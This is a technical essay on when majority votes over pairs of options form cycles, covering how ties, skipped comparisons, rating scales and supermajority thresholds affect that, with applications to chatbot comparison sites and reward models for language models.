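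Across all respondents, the steps of the cycle receive at most L − 1 times as many votes for as against. But if every step had a share of expressed votes above 1 − 1/L, each would have more than L − 1 times as many votes for as against. The same would then be true of the total, which is a contradiction.

With two levels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the threshold is one half, so cycles are impossible even if x beats y whenever more people prefer x to y than y to x. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents accept A, 45 accept B and 30 accept C. Those who accept both A and B, or neither, tie them, so A leads B by 60 − 45 = 15, however many accept both. Likewise, B leads C by 15 and A leads C by 30. The pairwise results always follow the number of people who accept each option, so they form a weak order. Larson, Matteo and Shelah (2018) also prove this in *What majority decisions are possible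 with possible abstaining*.

**Three levels.** The threshold rises to two thirds. Three respondents and six options show that it can't be lower.

| Respondent | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | B, E | C, F |
| 2 | B, E | C, F | A, D |
| 3 | C, F | A, D | B, E |

Two of the three respondents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and so on through D, E and F back to A. Each step in this six-step cycle has exactly two-thirds support, so any higher requirement breaks it. If respondents could rank all six options, the designer would have to require more than 83.3% to rule out cycles.

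Using a fixed number of rating levels lowers the threshold more when there are more options. For 20 options with five-star ratings, the threshold is 80% of expressed preferences, compared with 95% for full rankings. Crès also argues that coarser preferences make a decision in each pair more likely at any given threshold. However, ratings hide any preference a voter has between options at the same level.

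### A unanimous cycle

Sorting gives this protection only because its ties are transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Pairwise questions with an "equal" or "cannot say" button don't guarantee this, and without it three respondents can produce a cycle at any threshold on the share of expressed preferences.

| Respondent | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
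| 1 | A | tie or skip | tie or skip |
| 2 | tie or skip | B | tie or skip |
| 3 | tie or skip | tie or skip | C |
| For, against | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Share of expressed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each step has unanimous support among those who took a side, yet the steps form a cycle. Crès's argument doesn't apply because Respondent 1's answers don't sort the options into levels.

Nothing is wrong with such answers. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* describes people who judge by several criteria and prefer one option only if it does at least as well on all of them. If Respondent 1 is comparing three flats, A may be cheaper and larger than B, while C is the cheapest and smallest. She then prefers A to B but cannot choose between C and either of them. The coffee drinker's answers follow the same pattern for her cups with 0, 2 and 4 grams of sugar.

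Even a two-level scale can allow a cycle if respondents don't sort every option. Respondent 1 might accept A, reject B and never see C, while Respondent 2 accepts B, rejects C and never sees A, and Respondent 3 accepts C, rejects A and never sees B. A labelling project that divides the options among its annotators therefore can't rely on Crès's threshold, however coarse its scale.

Larson and colleagues ask which majority results are possible when voters may abstain on some pairs, an option wins if more voters prefer it than oppose it, and any preference a voter may hold can also occur with the options relabelled. If all voters are of the two-level type, the possible results are exactly the weak orders. If nobody states a preference, there are no wins. In a third case, every voter prefers each option to exactly as many others as she ranks above it, which requires a cycle in her own preferences.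 In all remaining cases, including voters with three levels and voters who state only one preference each, a suitable set of voters can produce any pattern of wins and ties, including cycles.

A simple majority can still avoid cycles when people use many levels overall. Barberà and Ehlers prove that wins are transitive if, for every three options, at most one respondent places all three at different levels. In their example, candidates stand in a row and elect one of themselves. Each candidate is indifferent among the people to her left and among the people to her right, so for any three candidates, only the middle one can place all three at different levels. The condition explains why some groups avoid cycles, but a designer can seldom be sure in advance that it holds.

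### What the expressed rate adds

The unanimous cycle depends on a low expressed rate p, which is one third because each respondent answers only one of the three pairs. If most people take a side on most pairs, a high enough threshold on the share of expressed preferences can still rule out a three-step cycle. We can find that threshold by counting.

Suppose n respondents compare three options and the expressed rate is p on every pair, so they state 3pn preferences in total. For each respondent, let s be the number of steps in the cycle that she supports and o the number she opposes. Her ties or missing answers determine how far s can exceed o.

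- If her ties carry over, s is at most 2o, by the argument about levels. At most two thirds of all stated preferences then support the cycle.
- If only her strict preferences carry over, s is at most o + 1, because anyone who supports two steps must oppose the third. Across all respondents, support exceeds opposition by at most n, so the supporting share of the 3pn preferences is at most 1/2 + 1/(6p).
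- If she may skip comparisons, she can support two steps and leave out the third. Then s is at most 2, total support is at most 2n, and the share is at most 2/(3p).

The weakest step's share can't exceed the average, so requiring a share above these values rules out the cycle. If p differs between the three pairs, the derivation still holds with the average of the three rates in place of p.

Thirty respondents can reach each limit at p = 0.8. In every row of the next table, the respondents who rank all three options split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The other respondents split evenly among the three rotated versions of their answers.

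| Third answer | Rank all three | The others | For and against each step | Share of expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties that carry over | 24 | 6 call all three options equal | 16 to 8 | 66.7% |
| Ties that may not carry over | 21 | 9 state one preference and two ties | 17 to 7 | 70.8% |
| Skipped comparisons | 12 | 18 state two preferences and skip one pair | 20 to 4 | 83.3% |

With 100 respondents, of whom 80 take a side on each pair, an option would need 54, 57 or 67 supporters to beat another if cycles are to be impossible. The number depends on what the 20 missing preferences mean. The differences between these thresholds grow as p, the share of respondents who take a side, falls.

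| Expressed rate p | Ties carry over | Ties may not carry over | Comparisons skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 66.7% | 68.5% | 74.1% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 66.7% | 73.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 77.8% | no safe level |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 83.3% | no safe level |
| 1/3 | 66.7% | no safe level | no safe level |

The last column restates the original bound, because a 2/(3p) share of expressed preferences always equals two thirds of all respondents. When p is two thirds or less, no option can win more than two thirds of all respondents, so a rule based on the share of all respondents avoids cycles by declaring every pair a tie. A rule based on the share of expressed preferences still declares winners, and may produce a cycle in which every win is unanimous among those who expressed a preference.

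Coding ties and skips separately can lower the majority needed to rule out a cycle. Suppose p is 0.7, strict preferences carry over, and most of the missing preferences are explicit ties. An analyst who can't tell ties from skips has to assume the worst and require more than 95.2%. An analyst who can tell them apart needs to allow only for the respondents who skipped something. If f is the fraction who skipped at least one of the three pairs, support exceeds opposition by at most (1 + f)n, and the threshold becomes 1/2 + (1 + f)/(6p). With f at 10%, the threshold is 76.2%.

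Changing the denominator doesn't reduce the number of supporters an option needs in the worst case. Heitzig defines majorities relative to all respondents, to those who are not undecided, and to those with a strict preference. The second version counts explicit ties in the total but excludes "cannot say". If 95% of respondents state a preference or a tie on each pair, the worst-case threshold for that version is 2/(3 × 0.95), or 70.2%. Since 70.2% of 95 people is two thirds of 100, an option needs as many supporters as before.

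All these limits assume that the same people could judge every pair. On a website where each visitor judges one pair of chatbots, like the respondents in the unanimous cycle, a visitor's consistency doesn't limit the results for other pairs. If the site assigns pairs at random, each observed share estimates the share if the whole group had judged that pair, and the limits apply to the whole group's shares instead of the raw counts.

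### Margins and graded answers

A required margin depends less on what a tie means. If strict preferences are transitive, each respondent supports at most one more step of a three-step cycle than she opposes. The three margins therefore add up to at most n, the number of respondents, and the smallest is at most n/3. Requiring a lead of more than a third of all respondents rules out the cycle whether or not ties are transitive. If respondents may skip pairs, each can support two steps and oppose none, which raises the limit on the smallest margin to 2n/3.

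Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi (2014), in *Triple-acyclicity in majorities based on difference in support*, prove the one-third result for graded answers too. Respondents answer on the 0-to-1 scale from García-Lapresta and Llamazares's example, where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is an absolute preference. An option wins if its total exceeds its rival's by more than a fixed amount.

With n respondents, a required lead of n/3 is enough to prevent cycles if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C at least as strongly as the weaker of those two preferences. Plain answers meet this condition whenever strict preferences are transitive, because every preference has full strength. If respondents need only prefer A to C by some amount, however small, Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi show that the required lead roughly doubles, to the whole-number part of 2n/3.

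| Respondent | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Respondent 1 absolutely prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers A to C by only 0.51 to 0.49. Each step of the cycle then has a lead of 1.98 (2.49 to 0.51), just under two thirds of the number of respondents. If the analyst ignores the grades and counts only which option each respondent prefers, each lead falls to 2 to 1 and the one-third threshold is again enough to prevent a cycle. Before using grades in the count, it is worth checking whether respondents who state two strong preferences in a row also state a strong one between the first option and the last.

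As averages, these thresholds are two thirds and about five sixths. An analyst who scores each tie as half a vote can use the same numbers. With three options and no skipped comparisons, an average above two thirds rules out a cycle, even if ties aren't transitive.

Transitive wins are much harder to guarantee. For graded answers, Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi report that a threshold guarantees them only if it is within one vote of the total number of respondents and people's preferences meet a strong consistency condition. For plain answers, suppose 98 of 100 respondents rank the options A, B, C, one ranks them C, A, B and one ranks them B, C, A. Then A leads B by 98, B leads C by 98, and A leads C by 96. If a win requires a lead of more than 97, A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C.

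### Thresholds for longer lists

The results of Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi cover cycles of three options. For plain answers, the counting arguments extend to longer cycles. In a cycle of m steps, a respondent whose strict preferences are transitive supports at most m − 2 more steps than she opposes, because if she supports m − 1 steps, she must oppose the remaining one. A respondent who may skip pairs can support m − 1 steps and oppose none.

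With ten options and a p of 0.8, no threshold on the share of expressed preferences rules out a cycle if ties may not carry over. Each respondent could support eight steps of a ten-step cycle and tie the other two. If the position of the ties rotated across respondents, every step would be unanimous among those expressing a preference. People who tie options only because they don't notice small differences can't produce this pattern, so the formulas for four or more options are stricter than necessary for them. Sorting the ten options into three levels lowers the threshold to two thirds.

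The final table gives the value that a share or margin must exceed to make a cycle impossible, though a smaller majority may make one improbable. If a formula for the share of expressed preferences gives 1 or more, no share can rule out a cycle. The rows for skipped comparisons also cover forms on which some people mark ties and others skip.

| Options | Third answer | Share of all | Share of expressed | Margin |
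|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none, or ties that carry over | 2/3 | 2/3 | n/3 |
| 3 | ties that may not carry over | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/(6p) | n/3 |
| 3 | skipped comparisons | 2/3 | 2/(3p) | 2n/3 |
| m | none, or ties that carry over | (m − 1)/m | (m − 1)/m | (m − 2)n/m |
| m | ties that may not carry over | (m − 1)/m | 1/2 + (m − 2)/(2mp) | (m − 2)n/m |
| m | skipped comparisons | (m − 1)/m | (m − 1)/(mp) | (m − 1)n/m |
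| any number, all sorted into at most L levels | ties that carry over | 1 − 1/L | 1 − 1/L | (1 − 2/L)n |

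## How ties and skipped answers change the chance of a cycle

The thresholds in the last table prevent cycles even for the worst possible set of answers, such as equal numbers of people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Real groups seldom split this way, so a simple majority of those who state a preference may avoid cycles most of the time. How often it produces a cycle depends on how the answers are distributed, and most of the research uses one of two probability models.

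Under impartial culture, each respondent's ranking is an independent random draw, with all rankings equally likely. With three options, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. Impartial anonymous culture instead considers only how many respondents have each ranking, and makes every possible set of these counts equally likely. If two people rank options A and B, they disagree half the time under impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture they disagree a third of the time, because the three possible outcomes (both prefer A, one prefers each, both prefer B) are equally likely.

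In large groups, impartial culture produces much closer results than the anonymous model. With 10,000 respondents, the share who prefer A to B falls between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time under impartial culture. Under the anonymous model, that share has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, so clear majorities are common.

With three options, no ties and a very large group, the chance of a cycle under impartial culture is 8.8%. Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, credit this result to a 1952 paper by Guilbaud. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) shows that the chance is one in sixteen, or 6.25%, under impartial anonymous culture. An impartial culture is evenly split on every pair, so its cycles come from chance differences between the people who happen to answer. Under impartial anonymous culture, one population in sixteen has majorities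 that form a cycle, and a large group reproduces that cycle.

### Ties that carry over

Ties lower both figures if each respondent's answers form a weak order. Fishburn and Gehrlein derived this for three, four and five options in *The paradox of voting* (1980), using mixtures of people with and without ties. In *Condorcet Winners and the Paradox of Voting* (1995), Jones, Radcliff and colleagues simulated elections in which all weak orders were equally likely. With three options and 1,000,001 voters, cycles occurred in 5.6% of their elections, compared with 8.8% for rankings without ties.

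Lepelley and Martin (2001) also studied weak orders, in *Condorcet's paradox for weak preference orderings*. Diss and colleagues calculate that, under the anonymous model, one option beats both others with probability 95.714%, which leaves 4.3% for cycles. Adding people who rank all three options equally doesn't change these probabilities, because they favour none of the options.

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scoring each respondent's answers on these three steps shows why ties help avoid cycles. A step scores +1 if the respondent supports it, −1 if she opposes it and 0 if she ties or skips the pair.

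| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B, C, A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C, A, B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A, C, B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The margin for each step is the sum of its column over all respondents. The group has a cycle if all three margins are positive, or the same cycle in reverse if all three are negative. If the margins were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a cycle would be 25%, the same as for a single respondent who guesses every answer.

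The margins aren't independent, because a respondent who supports one step of the cycle tends to oppose the next. Multiplying the first two columns gives +1 for two of the six rankings and −1 for the other four, an average of −1/3. The same holds for any two columns. Since every squared score is 1, the correlation between successive margins, r, is also −1/3. In a large group that is evenly split on every pair, the margins approximately follow a normal distribution, and

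chance of a cycle = 1/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin(r)

With r = −1/3, the formula gives 8.8%.

A respondent who ties A with B and prefers both to C has scores of 0, +1 and −1. Every weak order with exactly one tie gives these three numbers in some order, so she adds nothing to the sum of the margins. Such an order has only two levels, so a cycle is impossible if everyone answers this way.

The chance of a cycle falls gradually as more respondents have a tie. Suppose a fraction t of respondents have one tie, the rest have none, and all orders of each kind are equally common. A respondent with one tie scores zero on a third of the pairs, so the average squared score falls from 1 to 1 − t/3. The average product of two scores stays at −1/3. Dividing the average product by the average squared score gives r = −1/(3 − t), which is Gehrlein and Valognes' formula written in terms of t. Their version also allows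 for people who tie all three options, but these people don't affect r and aren't counted in t. In a group of 100 where 40 people have a full ranking, 40 have one tie and 20 tie all three options, t is 40/80 = 1/2 and the chance of a cycle is 5.4%.

The simulation by Jones and colleagues used the same mixture. Of the 13 weak orders on three options, six have one tie and six have none, so t is again one half. Their result of 5.6% is slightly above the formula's 5.4%, presumably because of simulation error.

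The effect is larger in very small groups. If three respondents rank the options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. If ties are allowed (weak orders), there are 2,197 combinations, but only the same 12 produce a cycle, so the chance falls to 0.5%. Van Deemen treated this case analytically in *The probability of the paradox of voting for weak preference orderings* (1999) and also found cycles considerably less likely with weak orders.

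Fewer cycles don't always mean more winners. Maassen and Bezembinder, in *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, require a winner to beat every rival outright. By this definition, three respondents produce a winner 94.4% of the time without ties, but only 66.4% of the time if all weak orders are equally likely. Nearly all of the remaining results in the second case are pairwise ties. A committee of three that adds an "equal" button therefore reduces its already small risk of cycles but creates a large risk of deadlock. Exact ties between options almost never happen in large groups, which fits the suggestion by Jones and colleagues that small committees are most at risk and mass elections with few options are least at risk.

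### Skipped comparisons

Published models of abstention usually remove whole ballots. Diss and colleagues do this, and *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* also compares the people who vote with the whole electorate. If respondents drop out entirely and at random, r stays at −1/3 and the chance of a cycle in a large group does not change. But survey respondents often answer some pairs and skip others. The following results for that case are derived from the correlation formula, not taken from published findings.

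Under impartial culture without ties, if each respondent skips each comparison independently with probability s, the average squared score falls to 1 − s. The product of two scores is nonzero only if the respondent answered both pairs, so its average becomes −(1 − s)²/3. Dividing this by the average squared score gives r = −(1 − s)/3.

| Value of t or s | Chance of a cycle if t of respondents have one tie | Chance of a cycle if s of comparisons are skipped |
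|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 21.8% |
| 1 | 0% | towards 25% |

Skipped answers raise the chance of a cycle because different people then decide different pairs, so each respondent's consistency does less to prevent one. On a website where each visitor judges one pair of chatbots, r is zero, and three evenly matched chatbots form a cycle a quarter of the time.

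The two columns use different scales, because someone with one tie still states a preference on two of her three pairs. If a form collects both ties and random skips, r = −(1 − s)/(3 − t). The effects cancel when s = t/3, meaning the share of comparisons that people skip equals the share of their answers that are ties. For example, if people skip 10% of comparisons and 10% of the remaining answers are ties, the chance of a cycle returns to 8.8%.

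It also matters which comparisons people skip. Suppose everyone has a full ranking and skips exactly one of the three pairs.

| Pair each respondent skips | r | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours in her ranking | −1/2 | 0% |
| One of the three at random | −1/6 | 17.0% |
| Her first and last choices | +1/2 | 50% |

A third of the answers are missing in every row, but the chance of a cycle ranges from zero to one half. Skipping a close pair has exactly the same effect on the result as calling it a tie, and makes cycles less likely. The last row is less natural, but it could arise if a project shows each annotator only items that are adjacent in her own ranking, because then nobody makes the comparison that would contradict a cycle. A project that chooses each new pair based on an annotator's earlier answers should check that it doesn't do this.

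Ties that are not transitive can also raise the chance of a cycle. The coffee drinker states one preference and two ties about her cups with 0, 2 and 4 grams of sugar. If half of the respondents answer as she does and the other half have full rankings, r is −1/4 and the chance of a cycle is 12.9%. If everyone answers as she does, the chance is 25%. A tie makes cycles less likely when the respondent's other two answers point in opposite directions around the cycle, which depends on the ties being transitive.

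Forcing people to answer makes a cycle more likely than letting them skip if they respond by guessing. If each person tosses a coin on a random 20% of the comparisons instead of skipping them, the guesses add noise to every margin and r becomes −(1 − s)²/3. The chance of a cycle is then 14.7%, compared with 12.1% if they skip.

### Impartial culture as the worst case

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) object to attributing the lower figures to ties. They prove in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, for three options and very large groups, the chance of a cycle reaches its maximum of 8.8% under impartial culture without ties. The proof covers all populations in which people have weak orders and the population's own majorities are transitive, with ties between options allowed. Adding people who are indifferent among all three options leaves the chance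 at 8.8%, and every other departure from impartial culture lowers it.

The proof has two cases. If the population is not evenly split on every pair, the chance of a cycle goes to zero as the group grows, because a cycle would require at least one majority in the sample to contradict a clear majority in the population. If it is evenly split on every pair, a more general version of the formula applies, with a separate correlation for each pair of margins. This formula is largest when all six rankings are equally common.

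For example, suppose nobody ranks two options as tied, and half of the people rank the options A, B, C while the other half rank them C, B, A, as they might if A is on the left, B in the centre and C on the right. The population is evenly split on every pair, but everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If a group drawn from this population has a majority for A over B, the same majority prefers B to C and A to C, so a cycle can't occur. Tsetlin and colleagues conclude that we can learn little about real decisions from the lower figures for weak orders, because almost any change to the model would have lowered them.

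This is a good argument against using ties to explain why cycles are rare in practice, as Jones and colleagues did. Gehrlein and Lepelley defend the use of such models in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, though they acknowledge that critics often attack them. But a designer choosing an answer format needs to know how the same people's results would change if the form allowed ties.

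Gehrlein and Valognes start with a population in which some people have ties, then force everyone to submit a full ranking by breaking ties at random. The six possible rankings are then equally common, so the population is an impartial culture again. If half of the people had one tie, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.4% to 8.8%, although nobody's opinion has changed. So in an evenly split group, letting people record ties does make a cycle less likely.

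The worst-case theorem doesn't limit the chance of a cycle when respondents skip comparisons. It assumes that every respondent's recorded answers form a weak order, and answers with random gaps usually don't. The chance can therefore rise to 12.1% or 17.0%, so 8.8% is not an upper limit for a survey with missing answers.

For more than three options, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that impartial culture is the worst case. They argue that a population can maximise the number of possible cycles only if it is evenly split on every pair, and that the chance of a cycle should be highest when every group of three options is in its own worst case.

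### Groups that are not evenly split

Few populations are perfectly balanced, so for most large groups the theorem's first part matters more than its second. If every pair has a clear majority and these majorities are transitive, a large enough random sample will almost certainly reproduce them. Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues discuss a standard example, the Mallows model, in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. In this model, a ranking is rarer the more swaps of neighbouring options separate it from a single reference ranking. Unless all rankings are equally likely, the probability that the first option in the reference ranking beats all others approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

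The sample size needed to avoid a cycle depends on the closest majority. Tsetlin and colleagues report that if the margin on every pair is at least 10% of the population (55 to 45, for instance), a sample of 951 voters avoids a cycle among three options with a probability of at least 99.7%. Near-ties require far larger samples. In an example adapted from theirs, 51% of the population rank the options A, B, C, while 24.5% rank them C, A, B and 24.5% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and B beats C with 75.5% each, and A beats C with 51%. The population has no cycle, but a sample will show one whenever C happens to beat A in it.

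| Sample size | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 101 | 42% |
| 1,001 | 26% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% |

In the smallest sample, the chance of a cycle is almost five times the supposed worst case of 8.8%, which applies only in the limit of very large groups. Tsetlin and colleagues show that, for any fixed sample size, the chance gets arbitrarily close to one half if the race between A and C is close enough.

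Random skipping has a milder effect here than in an evenly split group. If half of the 10,001 respondents skip the comparison between A and C, about 5,000 answers remain and the chance of a cycle rises to roughly 8%. More respondents would lower that chance again. In very large groups, the 6.25% chance of a cycle under the anonymous model doesn't change, because random skipping leaves every clear majority in place.

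Skipping is more dangerous when it depends on people's preferences. If a tenth of those who prefer A to C skip that pair while everyone who prefers C answers it, 45.9% of the population chooses A and 49% chooses C. The answers then form a cycle that does not exist in the population, and collecting more answers makes the cycle look more certain.

Cycles are more likely when every pair is nearly tied. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) considers large groups under impartial culture in which every margin turns out to be tiny, even compared with the square root of the number of voters. Every combination of pairwise winners is then about equally likely, so three options form a cycle about 25% of the time. The chance before the results are known is 8.8%, which is too low an estimate for a survey that ends with three nearly level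 options.

### Many options

More options create more possible cycles. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other. If no two options tie and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Under impartial culture with many voters and no ties, Hazła and colleagues give the chance of a Condorcet winner as 91.2% for 3 options, 51.1% for 10 and 25.5% for 27. The chance that all results fit into one ranking can be even lower, because there may be cycles among the options below the winner.

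The three-option formula also gives the expected number of cycles in a long list. Ten options contain 120 groups of three. If each group has an 8.8% chance of a cycle, there will be 10.5 three-step cycles on average, although they tend to occur together.

Rating scales reduce this number, and the correlation formula shows by how much. Suppose each respondent rates each option independently and at random on a scale of L equally likely levels. Two options then get the same rating with probability 1/L, and working out the products gives r = −(L + 1)/(3L). This result is also a derivation and applies to large groups.

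| Format | Chance of a cycle among 3 options | Average number of three-step cycles among 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0% | 0 |
| Three levels | 3.0% | 3.6 |
| Five levels | 5.4% | 6.4 |
| Ten levels | 7.1% | 8.5 |
| Full ranking | 8.8% | 10.5 |
| One pair per respondent | 25% | 30 |

In an evenly split group, five-star ratings remove about two fifths of the cycles that full rankings would produce, and ten-level ratings remove about a fifth.

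A language model can write any number of responses to the same question, so annotators may have to compare a very long list. A reward model is a program that gives each response a single score and guides the training of the language model. Its scores can match the majority on every pair only if the majorities contain no cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

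The chance of at least one cycle rises with the number of responses. Under impartial culture with three annotators, any group of three responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, whose outcomes are independent, so the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is 43.5%. The same calculation gives at least 85% for 100 responses and at least 99.7% for 300. The true figures are higher because a cycle can also include responses from different groups.

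Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a weight for its popularity. An annotator draws her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the list of responses grows. A long list must then contain many responses of nearly equal popularity, and a few annotators can't rank those reliably.

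The theorems hold the number of annotators fixed and let the number of responses grow. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites this result as if cycles became almost certain when the pool of annotators grows. With a fixed list of responses, adding annotators can make cycles less likely. In the Luce model, the response with the larger weight always has majority support in the population. For example, two thirds of the population prefer a response with twice the weight of another. If all weights differ, these majorities follow the order of the weights, so by the argument of Tsetlin and colleagues the chance of a cycle goes to zero as the number of annotators grows.

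A cycle may also matter little. With three annotators under impartial culture, the expected share of three-response groups that form a cycle is 1 in 18, regardless of the list's length. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them, by 53%, 52% and 51%. A project that only needs the best response could ignore that cycle.

A Condorcet winner becomes rare when the list of options is long. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) calculates how fast the chance falls for a fixed odd number of voters under impartial culture. With three voters, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options roughly halves it. Liu and colleagues find nearly the same rate under the Luce model with bounded weights.

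All these results for long lists of responses assume that annotators rank the responses without ties, so they don't apply to two-level labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

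## Choosing a smaller majority

A threshold that makes cycles impossible leaves many pairs undecided. Suppose a large group ranks three options without ties, and every distribution of its members over the six rankings is equally likely (the impartial anonymous culture). One option then has the support of more than two thirds of the group in only 42% of pairs. A 60% threshold decides 63% of pairs, and a 55% threshold decides 81%.

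Whether a smaller majority is enough to prevent cycles depends on what causes them. In the earlier example, the population has no cycle, but only 51% prefer A to C. If any lead counts as a win, 26% of samples of 1,001 people show a cycle. If an option needs more than 55% to win, fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples do, because C would need at least 551 supporters against A and the expected number is about 490. But if the population splits evenly among three rotated rankings, each preference in the cycle has two-thirds support, so a 55% requirement doesn't prevent the cycle.

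A smaller majority is therefore defensible when the designer can accept an occasional cycle and has reason to believe the group is not close to that even three-way split.

### The 53% result for long lists

The lowest threshold in the literature comes from Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super Majority Rules*. They too make every distribution over the rankings equally likely, and they calculate an upper limit on the fraction of distributions that produce a cycle. With m options and a required share τ, the limit is

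m! × ((1 − τ) / 0.4714)^(m!)

Here m! is the number of possible rankings, which is 6 for three options, 120 for five and 5,040 for seven. Once τ exceeds 0.5286, the fraction in brackets is below 1, and raising it to such a large power soon makes it tiny. Balasko and Crès conclude that cycles become rare above about 53%.

This holds only for long lists. As MacIver points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, a limit above 1 carries no information because no probability can exceed 1.

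| Options | Limit at 53% | Limit at 54% | Pairs in which an option exceeds 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 89% |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 77% |
| 5 | 84 | 6.4 | 51% |
| 6 | 85 | 0.000016 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.0016 | practically 0 | 0.002% |

For three to five options, the formula gives no information at either threshold. With three options, it still allows a 75% chance of a cycle under a two-thirds rule, even though that rule makes a cycle impossible.

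MacIver filled part of the gap by simulation. With three options, about a quarter of the cycles that occur under simple majority remain when a 54% majority is required. Reducing the chance of a cycle to below one in a thousand takes a 59% majority with three options and 57% with four. His program was too slow for five options, but the formula limits the chance to 6 in a million at 59%. He settled on 60% as a rule of thumb, though he warned that no real population follows the uniform model and that people may choose the options to manipulate the vote.

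The last column of the table shows why cycles become rare when there are many options. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, proved that in this model any threshold above one half makes cycles rare as the number of options grows, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". More options mean more possible rankings, and a random distribution then spreads people more evenly over them, which brings every pair closer to 50–50. The share preferring one option to another has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points with three options, 10 with four and 0.7 with seven. With seven options, hardly any pair reaches 53%, so there are almost no wins to form a cycle. Under simple majority, where any lead counts as a win, Tovey found that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

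A designer can't rely on 53% for real surveys of seven options, because these usually have some clear majorities and the model almost never produces such results.

### Exact figures for three options

For three options, Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi calculated the chance of a cycle exactly. Let a be the required lead as a fraction of the group, so that 0.1 means a lead of more than 10 among 100 people. If nobody ties, the required share is 0.5 + a/2. In a large group, under the same model,

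chance of a cycle = (1 − 3a)^5 / 16

for a up to one third, and zero beyond that. The chance is 6.25% when any lead counts, 1.05% at a = 0.1 (a 55% share) and 0.06% at a = 0.2 (a 60% share).

The exponent printed in the manuscript appears to be 3, but the table of values fits 5. An exponent of 3 would give 2.1% at a = 0.1, twice the figure in the table. It would also leave 44% of cycles under a 54% majority requirement, whereas an exponent of 5 leaves a quarter, as MacIver found.

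The 5 arises because six shares that add up to 1 can vary in five independent ways. If a distribution produces a cycle when any lead counts, replacing a fraction 3a of the group with people who split evenly among the three rankings behind that cycle makes every lead in the cycle greater than a. Every distribution with three such leads can be produced this way. The set of distributions that produce a cycle therefore keeps its shape but shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3a in each of five dimensions.

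In small groups, whether a cycle can occur depends on which leads are possible. Four people who rank the options without ties can't produce a cycle, because each of its three leads would have to be at least 2, and the three can't add up to more than 4. Five people produce a cycle 4.8% of the time, but never if the rule requires a lead of more than 1, which means at least four of the five must prefer one option to the other.

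When respondents may rank options as tied, there are 13 possible rankings instead of six. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi found this case too complex for a general formula, so they calculated results for individual group sizes. The next table gives the results for 100 respondents, again with every distribution equally likely. A result is consistent if all three pairs, including undecided ones, fit into a single ranking, which may include ties.

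| Lead must exceed | Cycle, no ties | Cycle, ties allowed | Consistent, no ties | Consistent, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

Without ties, the lead among 100 people is always an even number, so requiring a lead of more than 2 is the same as requiring more than 3. With ties, the lead can be any whole number, and each extra vote required removes some cycles. Requiring a lead of more than 3 removes about 60% of the cycles with ties, but only about a quarter without them. This is partly because, when ties are allowed, an average of about 77 of the 100 people take a side on each pair, which makes the leads smaller.

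### Undecided pairs that do not fit together

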